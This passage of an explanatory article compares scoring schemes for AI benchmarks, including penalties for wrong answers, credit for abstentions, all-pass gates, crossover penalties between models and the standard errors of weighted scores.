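| Expected score | Answers only when 95% sure | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, F-score | 0.173 | 0.455 |
| Model B, F-score | 0.900 | 0.895 |
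| Model A, net score | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Model B, net score | 0.81 | 0.79 |

To maximize its F-score, Model A should give its 40% answers and Model B should withhold them. Both should withhold them to maximize their net scores. There seems to be little reason to treat the models differently, since a wrong date does a reader the same harm whether or not the model knows many other dates. The F-score implicitly sets an error penalty that depends on the model and the difficulty of the test, even though the evaluator never chooses one.

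The F-score can also hide a large difference in the number of errors. In results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku had an F-score of 8.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o-mini had 8.6, even though Claude 3 Haiku was wrong on 19.6% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini on 90.5%. GPT-4o-mini's higher share of correct answers, 8.6% compared with 5.1%, offset more than four times as many errors.

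An older relative of the F-score has a worse flaw, because wrong answers can raise it. *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019) proposes a "QA Score" for systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Earlier work had assumed that such systems always answer, so the QA Score allows for abstention. It is the harmonic mean of the answer rate (*A*/*n*) and the share of answers that are right (*c*/*A*). The answer rate counts wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a system attempts 30 of 100 questions and gets 24 right. Its answer rate is 30%, 80% of its answers are right, and its QA Score is 0.44. If it then gives ten more answers, all wrong, the two rates become 40% and 60%, and the QA Score rises to 0.48, while the F-score falls from 0.37 to 0.34. In general, a wrong answer raises the QA Score whenever the answer rate is far enough below the share of answers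 that are right.

### Crediting abstentions at the model's accuracy

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) propose a different measure, c@1, in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*. It gives each right answer one point and each abstention a fraction of a point equal to the model's accuracy. gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22 points for its 22 right answers and 11.4 for its 52 abstentions (0.22 each), for a total of 33.4 out of 100. o4-mini gets 24 points for its right answers and 0.24 for its single abstention, for a total of 24.2.

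Peñas and Rodrigo designed c@1 for reading tests with one correct option per question. They show that it rewards a system for replacing wrong answers with abstentions while keeping the same number of right ones, a change that would not affect accuracy. *A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) includes c@1 among its measures because giving no answer is usually better than giving a wrong one, which confuses users and undermines trust in the system.

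The formula can be read as assuming that the model would have been right on the skipped questions as often as on the test as a whole. That is generous, since a model mostly skips questions it finds difficult. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, only about 9% of its extra answers were right, while c@1 would have credited each abstention at the model's original accuracy of 16%. But some generosity is needed, because a model gains by abstaining only if the credit exceeds its chance of guessing right.

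With *u* abstentions, replacing one of them with an answer raises the expected c@1 when

*p* > *c* / (*n* + *u* − 1)

The threshold is lower than the model's accuracy if the model abstains often, because each right answer also raises the credit for every remaining abstention. The threshold is about 15% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini.

For strong models, c@1 is much stricter than the F-score. Model B would get a c@1 of 0.94 by answering only the 90 questions it is sure of. If it were 70% sure of the other ten, instead of 40%, answering them too would lower its c@1 to 0.925 but raise its F-score from 0.90 to 0.925. The F-score's threshold never exceeds 50%, while that of c@1 approaches 100% for a model that is nearly always right. For weak models, c@1 is too lenient. A legal AI system with an accuracy of 20% has a c@1 threshold of about 20% or less, so it could raise its score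 with answers that are wrong three times out of four, even though c@1 is meant to discourage misleading answers.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, uses a weighted average with a penalty of 1, multiplied by 100:

Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *n*

Jackson and colleagues took the idea of a fixed penalty from SimpleQA and set the penalty equal to the reward for a right answer. Partly correct answers and abstentions count only in *n*.

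The test had 6,000 questions at launch, covering 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed because that tests knowledge of a particular page rather than of Python.

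Models answer without web access or documents. The prompt discourages wrong answers but doesn't specify how much lower they score than abstentions, so a model can't work out from it that answering scores better on average than abstaining only when its confidence is above 50%.

When Artificial Analysis published the first results in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus was first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that no real model came close to abstaining on everything. The model that abstained most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

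The scores were low partly because Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many labs and deliberately kept the set difficult. On an easier test, the same models could have scored well above zero without being any better at predicting which questions they would answer correctly.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, *i* / (*n* − *c*). This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly correctly or skipped. The table gives the rate for four of the launch models, along with the share of all questions each model answered wrongly, calculated from the rate and the accuracy. The last two index values are also calculated from the rounded percentages.

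| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | Just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | About −10 |

The overall index also averages across subjects, and different models led in different subjects. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science and mathematics. The health score would have been more useful than the overall ranking to someone choosing a model for medical questions.

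Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis now calls the index the "Net Score". By December, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 67, a score high enough that always abstaining is no longer a competitive strategy. Given the model's accuracy of 79%, that score means it was wrong on about 12% of the questions and abstained or was partly correct on the remaining 9%.

### What the hallucination rate leaves out

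The "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one, but it can easily be misread as the share of all its answers that are false. In early 2026, VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly and was wrong on 88% of those, which is about 40% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much lower hallucination rate, 58%, but was wrong on about 33% of all questions.

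The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to give a correct one, but not how often it fails. On version 1.1, the two lowest rates were 4%, for versions of Gemini 4, and the third lowest was 8%, for a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B. A model can get a rate this low while knowing almost nothing. For example, a model with 2 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 90 abstentions would have a rate of 8/98, or 8%, even though four out of five of its answers were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, has a rate of about 57% (12/21), although roughly seven out of eight of its answers are right.

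A correct answer can raise the hallucination rate. When a model replaces an abstention with a correct answer, the number of errors stays the same, but the denominator, the number of questions without a correct answer, falls by one. The rate therefore rises if the model has made any errors. Replacing an abstention with a wrong answer also raises the rate, so answering a question never gives a lower hallucination rate than abstaining.

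This would be harmless if the rate only ever appeared beside accuracy. But Artificial Analysis also uses it in the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 leaves out the net score. It gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the test contributes up to 15 of the index's 100 points:

10 × *c*/*n* + 5 × (1 − *i*/(*n* − *c*))

Suppose a model has 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions. This is close to Claude Fable 5.2's result if the remaining 9% were all abstentions. The table shows how the model's contribution changes if it learns some of the answers it used to skip.

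| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index contribution | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 10.04 | 67 |
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10.00 | 68 |
| 88 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 8.80 | 76 |

One additional right answer lowers the contribution from 10.04 to 10.00. Learning all nine answers lowers the model's index by more than one point, although the model gets more questions right and makes no more mistakes. At 79 right answers, the model would score higher by abstaining than by answering a question, however confident it is, because even an answer that is certain to be right lowers the score.

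For a large test, the anomaly appears when the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions without a correct answer. Here that share is 21%, so the anomaly appears at rates above 42%. The rate can't exceed 100%, so the anomaly can appear only for models with an accuracy above 50%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini's results on SimpleQA, the formula would give a sensible break-even confidence of about 45%. Version 4 of the index was more vulnerable because, according to VentureBeat, it weighted the two parts equally, at 6.25% each. With equal weights, the hallucination rate only has to exceed the share of questions without a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%, far above its 46% share of such questions.

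Artificial Analysis could reasonably reply that the second part is meant to measure what a model does when it lacks the answer. A model with 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones never declines to answer, and a user may well want to know that. The anomaly also depends on which questions a model learns to answer. If it learned the same share of the questions it used to get wrong as of those it used to skip, its hallucination rate would stay the same and its index would go up. The effect is also small compared with the 100 points of the full index.

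Still, an overall score should not fall because a model gave a correct answer. Dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions easily avoids this, and the score becomes 10 × *c*/*n* + 5 × (1 − *i*/*n*). This is a weighted average with an error penalty of 0.5 and a break-even confidence of 33% for every model. One more right answer would raise the score of the model in the table from 12.3 to 12.4. Artificial Analysis could still publish the hallucination rate separately.

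### Scores with gates

All the formulas so far let good results make up for bad ones. With a penalty of 1, one correct answer cancels out one false answer. That seems wrong for some kinds of work. A lawyer who receives a memo with an invented contract clause may not care that the other fifty points are right. Some benchmarks therefore use a gate, which is a requirement that the model must meet or score zero on the whole task.

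The legal AI company Harvey intends its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) to help law firms see where AI agents are capable enough to use. LAB has a strict "all-pass" rule, under which an agent's work counts only if it meets every grading criterion. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes an example in which an agent reviews the documents for a fictional $458 million company takeover and drafts a memo for the deal team and the board. To count, the memo must meet all 57 pass-or-fail criteria, which cover nine legal issues.

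Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 private tasks. Version 1.1 added a second gate after Harvey's studies found that invented content strongly affects which documents legal experts prefer. One model flags possible false statements in each document, and a second check confirms or dismisses each flag. The task scores zero if even one confirmed hallucination is "material", meaning it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors don't affect the score.

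Three judges grade each document, and the score for a task that passes the hallucination check is the share of judges who find that it meets every criterion. These are some of the results in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*:

| Model | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
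| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark 1.3 passes a larger share of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen but ranks tenth by gated score. An average over criteria would make it look like the best choice for legal work, even though it makes more than 1.5 material false statements per document on average.

The gated scores are far below the pass rates because each task has 44 to 90 criteria, with a median of 55. A model with an independent 94.4% chance of passing each of 55 criteria would pass all of them only about 4% of the time. Astra for Law's score of 20.8% is higher, which suggests that its failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

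An all-pass score gives the same result to a document that fails one criterion as to one that fails all of them. To show the difference, Artificial Analysis also publishes "near-pass" rates that allow one or two missed criteria. The hallucination gate similarly does not depend on the number of false statements within a task. A model with ten material hallucinations fails one task if they are all in one document, but ten tasks if each is in a different document.

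The hallucination gate also covers only statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. It doesn't cover citations of court decisions or statutes, so a memo could cite a court decision that doesn't exist and still pass.

Gates also amplify grading mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a document meets, and that these mistakes are independent. A document that meets all 55 of its criteria would then have only a 58% chance of passing. Near the top of a leaderboard that uses gates, it could be hard to tell whether the remaining failures come from mistakes by the models or by the judges.

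Under all-pass grading, a gate can encourage guessing. Suppose the criteria for a memo require a contract's end date, and the agent is unsure of it. Leaving the date out fails the criterion and scores zero, and so does a wrong guess, so guessing is worthwhile at any confidence above 0%, just as under plain accuracy. Abandoning the task also scores zero, so the agent can't gain by giving up. The gate discourages only unsupported statements that no criterion asks for, since those can reduce the score to zero without helping the agent pass.

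The incentive changes if a task can earn partial credit before the gate applies. In AutomationBench-AA, the office-workflow test in the Intelligence Index, an agent has objectives to complete and "guardrails", conditions that it must not break. It scores the share of objectives completed, or zero if it breaks any guardrail. Suppose an agent has already earned a share *s* and is considering an action that would earn a further share *g* if it succeeds but break a guardrail if it fails. Acting raises the expected score when

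*p*(*s* + *g*) > *s*, or *p* > *s* / (*s* + *g*)

An agent with 80% of the objectives complete should risk the action for another 10% only if it is more than 89% sure of success. With 20% complete, it needs to be only 67% sure, and with nothing complete it has no credit to lose. The implied error penalty is *s*/*g*, where *s* is the credit already earned and *g* is the credit the action would add, so the penalty grows as the agent earns more credit. This makes some sense if breaking a guardrail ruins the finished work, but less if the action harms something outside the task, such as a customer's records, because that harm doesn't depend on how much of the task is complete.

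FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test in the same index, combines both kinds of grading. A change to a software project scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check, and otherwise earns a weighted score on the remaining criteria. This distinguishes between faults that would make maintainers reject a change and faults that would only annoy them.

Evaluators can also apply the all-pass idea to repeated attempts. In AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test, a model answers each question five times and gets credit only if it is right every time. Artificial Analysis reasons that an analyst is useful only if nobody has to recheck the answers. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right on each attempt would get credit for about 33% of the questions (0.8⁵), while a model that always answers the same 80% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest would get credit for 80%. Both models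 average 80% accuracy, but a user could learn which questions the second one answers reliably.

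## When the scheme changes the ranking

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, and an error penalty of 1 puts them the other way round. At some penalty in between, the two models tie. By OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini's points per 100 questions equal o4-mini's when

22 − 26*L* = 24 − 75*L*, or *L* = 2/49, which is about 0.04

So o4-mini ranks first only if a wrong answer costs less than about a twenty-fifth of what a right answer earns.

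### Crossover penalties

In general, suppose model B gives more right answers than model A but also more wrong ones. They tie at the crossover penalty:

*L* = (extra right answers from B) / (extra wrong answers from B)

B ranks higher below the crossover, and A ranks higher above it. The break-even confidence at the crossover is the net share of B's additional answers that are right. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gives 51 more answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini and gets 2 more right, a net share of about 4%. Someone choosing between the two models only has to decide whether additional answers of that quality are worth having.

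If one model has at least as many right answers as another and fewer wrong ones, it ranks higher at every penalty above zero, so people can choose between the two without agreeing on a penalty.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) re-scored published results from four groups of models in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* and found eight pairs that swap places at penalties below 2.3. In one pair from AA-Omniscience, a model with 16% accuracy overtakes one with 39% at a penalty of 0.834. They point out that reversals are unsurprising, since two score lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. A reversal matters only if it happens at a penalty that someone would use.

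Jackson and colleagues published accuracy and hallucination rates for four launch models on AA-Omniscience. These rates are enough to calculate every crossover among the models, though only approximately, because the published percentages are rounded.

| Error penalty | Break-even confidence | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.16 | 0–14% | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
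| 0.16 to 0.36 | 14–27% | Grok 4, Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| 0.36 to 0.83 | 27–45% | Claude 4.1 Opus, Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| 0.83 to 1.34 | 45–57% | Claude 4.1 Opus, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 |
| 1.34 to 2.25 | 57–69% | Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Grok 4, GPT-5 |
| Above 2.25 | Above 69% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.1 Opus, Grok 4, GPT-5 |

Grok 4 ranks above GPT-5 at every penalty because it was first in accuracy at launch and made fewer errors. At the benchmark's penalty of 1, Claude 4.5 Haiku ranks above GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues mention that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5, which would reverse that order even if neither model changed. Above a penalty of about 1.17, all four models score below zero, so the last two swaps are between models that would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

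A table like this takes little more room than a leaderboard, and readers can look up the penalty that suits them. It is valid only if the answers stay the same at every penalty. If the prompt states the penalty, the models may answer differently at each value, so the evaluator has to rerun the test for each one.

### One product comparison at four penalties

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports scores under several penalties for three commercial systems that search a customer's documents before answering. The systems answered the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified three times each and were not told the scoring rule.

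| System | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

OpenAI's system leads at all four penalties, although Gemini's is more accurate (96.8% against 94.8%). Gemini and CustomGPT.ai swap ranks at a penalty of about 5.6.

That swap depends on a grading decision as well as on the penalty. For 18 of the questions, the documents did not contain the answer, and Do Rosario and colleagues counted any answer to them as wrong, even a true one. Over the three runs, Gemini's system gave 33 true answers to these questions and CustomGPT.ai's gave 6. If these had counted as correct, Gemini would have stayed ahead up to a penalty of about 13. The rule is reasonable for a product that is supposed to answer only from the customer's documents, but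 it also benefits the product of CustomGPT.ai, where Do Rosario and colleagues work, as they disclose.

### Six schemes from education

*Check The Scoreboard* tested how much the ranking of 31 models depends on the scheme, using 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. The schemes included the exam deduction, confidence-based marking, two versions of elimination, probability allocation and "answer until correct". In probability allocation, the model divides its confidence among all the options and gets a score based on the Brier formula. In "answer until correct", the model is told when it is wrong and tries again. With four options, it earns 1 point for a correct answer on the first try, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the fourth.

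The table compares each ranking with the accuracy ranking on ARC, a test of grade-school science. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. Three rows use plain accuracy and change only how the questions are presented.

| Change | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
| Options in a different order | 0.96 |
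| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Exam deduction for wrong answers | 0.94 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| Probability allocation | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination | 0.80 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 0.80 |

The exam deduction and confidence-based marking changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. The other four schemes changed it more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, tied for first by accuracy but ranked 18th under the elimination scheme.

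Some of this movement is weak evidence of differences in ability. Because ARC is so easy, 21 of the 31 models scored between 95.6% and 98.1%, and a few questions can move a model several places. Format failures probably contributed too. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% of the questions right under plain accuracy but scored exactly zero under probability allocation. That would require almost total confidence in wrong options on every question, so unreadable replies are a more likely cause. GLM-4.6 fell from 14th to 30th under the same scheme. Without these two models, the correlation calculated from the published ranks is about 0.91 instead of 0.86.

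A model with a large lead can stay first under every scheme. On SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks, GPT-5 led by nine percentage points on accuracy and also came first under all six alternatives. Lower in the ranking, GPT-4.1 rose from 17th to 4th when it could try again after a mistake.

Answer until correct also produced the ranking closest overall to that of LLM Arena, a site where people vote for the model reply they prefer. In a comparison on ARC, limited to GPT and open-weight models, its rank correlation with the Arena was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for accuracy. A variant in which the model reviews its own first answer reached 0.89. The scheme may therefore be useful for predicting popularity, but people can prefer a reply that isn't accurate. Repeated attempts also use many more tokens, with the median input on SuperGPQA growing from about 1,600 tokens to 46,000.

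### When a penalty matters

*Check The Scoreboard* and AA-Omniscience seem to disagree about whether penalties greatly change model rankings, but they tested very different conditions. The exam deduction is only a third of a point for a wrong answer on a four-option question, and most models rarely abstained on the easier tests, so the deduction was unlikely to reorder them. The penalty on AA-Omniscience was three times as large, and the four models in the crossover table differed widely in how often they were wrong.

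Penalties can also matter a great deal in benchmarks that don't involve abstention. SWE-fficiency, a test of how much faster a model can make existing software, combines speedups in a way that lets a few very bad results dominate. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), the worst ten tasks carry 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in a submission's score. Limiting how much any one task could lower the score changed the rank of six of the eight submissions and reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs.

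A claim that a penalty changes a leaderboard is more useful if it includes which pairs of models swap places and at what penalties.

### Partial credit in Vietnam's graduation exam

Two models with the same number of right answers can still get different marks if the scheme scores answers in groups. Vietnam's national high school graduation exam has done this since 2025. In Part II, each question has four true-or-false statements, and the marks rise steeply toward a perfect set:

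| Statements judged correctly | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official mark | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Proportional mark | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Coin flips would earn an average of 0.31 per question under the official marks and 0.50 under proportional ones.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents THPT-Ladder, a benchmark of 632 questions from 21 of these exams in 11 subjects. The grader follows the education ministry's answer keys and marking rules. Eight models took the benchmark in Vietnamese. On Part II, their official marks were lower than proportional marks by 0.020 (GPT-5.5) to 0.159 (InternVL3.5-8B) points per question.

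Scores can depend heavily on how correct answers are grouped into questions. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B got 11 of 16 statements right, the same number as a fixed pattern of answers chosen without regard to the questions. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right on the four questions, for 1.75 points, while the fixed pattern got 2, 4, 1 and 4, for 2.35. The scoring rule is meant to reward complete understanding, but here it gave lucky answers the higher score. Such accidents are easy to find with only four questions.

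Ranking the eight models by official marks instead of by the share of statements judged correctly reverses only one pair, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-27B. Their official averages are 0.881 and 0.884, a difference of about a quarter of a point over all of Part II.

Nguyen and colleagues report a more striking change on the 2025 history exam, where Qwen3.5-27B would rank at the 90th percentile of 481,293 candidates with proportional marks but ranks at the 77th with official ones. The lower figure is the fair one because the candidates were also marked under the official rule. The 90th percentile compares a leniently marked model with strictly marked students. It is unknown where the model would rank if everyone had proportional marks.

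### The sampling error of a weighted score

Any benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Let *c* and *w* be the shares of right and wrong answers. With an error penalty of *L*, the variance of the points on one question is

*c* + *L*²*w* − (*c* − *Lw*)²

Dividing by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. For gpt-5-thinking-mini's rates on a test of 1,000 questions, it would be:

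| Error penalty | Score | Standard error | Standard error divided by 1 + *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 3 | −0.56 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
| 9 | −2.12 | 0.130 | 0.013 |

The standard error grows tenfold, but the last column shows that nearly all of this comes from the wider scale. At a penalty of 1, a 95% interval (about two standard errors either side of the score) would run from about −0.08 to 0.00, so 1,000 questions would barely be enough to distinguish this model from one that always abstains. Using SimpleQA's full 4,326 questions would halve the standard error, which is enough to distinguish them clearly.

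To compare two models that took different tests, an evaluator adds their variances. If both models took the same test, this usually overstates the uncertainty, because they tend to find the same questions hard. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models' points on each question and works out the standard error of those differences:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

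*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. For two typical models that solve about half of the problems, an unpaired test can detect a difference of 11 percentage points, and a paired test can detect a difference of 8. If each model also answers every problem many times and the evaluator averages the results, the detectable difference falls to between 2 and 4 points.

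A model may answer the same question differently each time, and averaging repeated runs reduces the uncertainty this causes. It can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times for a sample of models and found that scores varied by at most about half a point on the index's scale of −100 to 100. That range reflects only the variation between runs. With 6,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives Claude 4.1 Opus's score of 4.8 a standard error of about 1.

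At the top of its current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort settings, with scores of 67, 65 and 64 on 3,000 questions. In an unpaired comparison, the difference between any two of these scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the top two look tied. A paired test might well separate them, because versions of one model probably share most of their mistakes, but the published percentages aren't enough to run one.

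In their comparison of document-search systems, Do Rosario and colleagues paired the results by question. At a penalty of 4, Gemini led CustomGPT.ai by 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.090. Because the interval includes zero, it is unclear which of the two ranked second.

Such ties are common. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found more than one model in the leading group on 12 of 14 benchmarks. The first-place model probably also had some luck, and on seven of the benchmarks the estimated correction to its score exceeded one percentage point. Published error bars may be too narrow to show this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

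### Scores from different question sets

When Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, for a net score of 0.20. If the evaluator drops 25 of the questions the model got right, the model has 25 right and 30 wrong out of 75, and its net score is −0.07. Scores from version 1 therefore can't be compared with scores from version 1.1, and neither can be compared with SimpleQA scores.

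Crossover penalties are less sensitive to dropped questions. Dropping a question on which two models had the same result doesn't change the difference in their right answers or in their wrong answers, so their order stays the same at every penalty. The order can change only if the models had different results on some of the dropped questions.

Nguyen and colleagues deal with changes in difficulty by comparing each model with the students who sat the same exam. A mark of 6 out of 10 in economics and law beat 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026. This works for placing a model among students, but not for comparing models across years. There was no detectable relationship between an exam's difficulty for students and its difficulty for models, so a percentile among students doesn't correct for the latter.

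A safer way to link two versions is to run the same models on both, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1. It also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. Carefully matched question sets can evidently give nearly interchangeable scores.

### What readers need in order to apply their own weights

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error of each score and, for each pair of models, the difference, its standard error and the correlation between their results. Readers who want to change the weights need more:

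- the number of attempts in every category, including partly correct answers, format failures and runs that broke down
- the rules for assigning categories, especially for replies that hedge or guess after an "I don't know"
- the full prompt, including any penalty it stated
- the version of the question set
- each model's category on each question, so that readers can make paired comparisons at any penalty

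An evaluator can release the last item without exposing a private test by replacing the questions with code numbers. Do Rosario and colleagues released the complete logs of their comparison, so readers can check the effect of the 18 unanswerable questions.

Many leaderboards don't report each outcome category separately. A reader can use a model's accuracy and hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience to calculate its share of wrong answers and apply any error penalty. But those two figures don't separate partly correct answers from abstentions, so a reader who wants to give half a point for partly correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is "24.8", can't work out the ranking.
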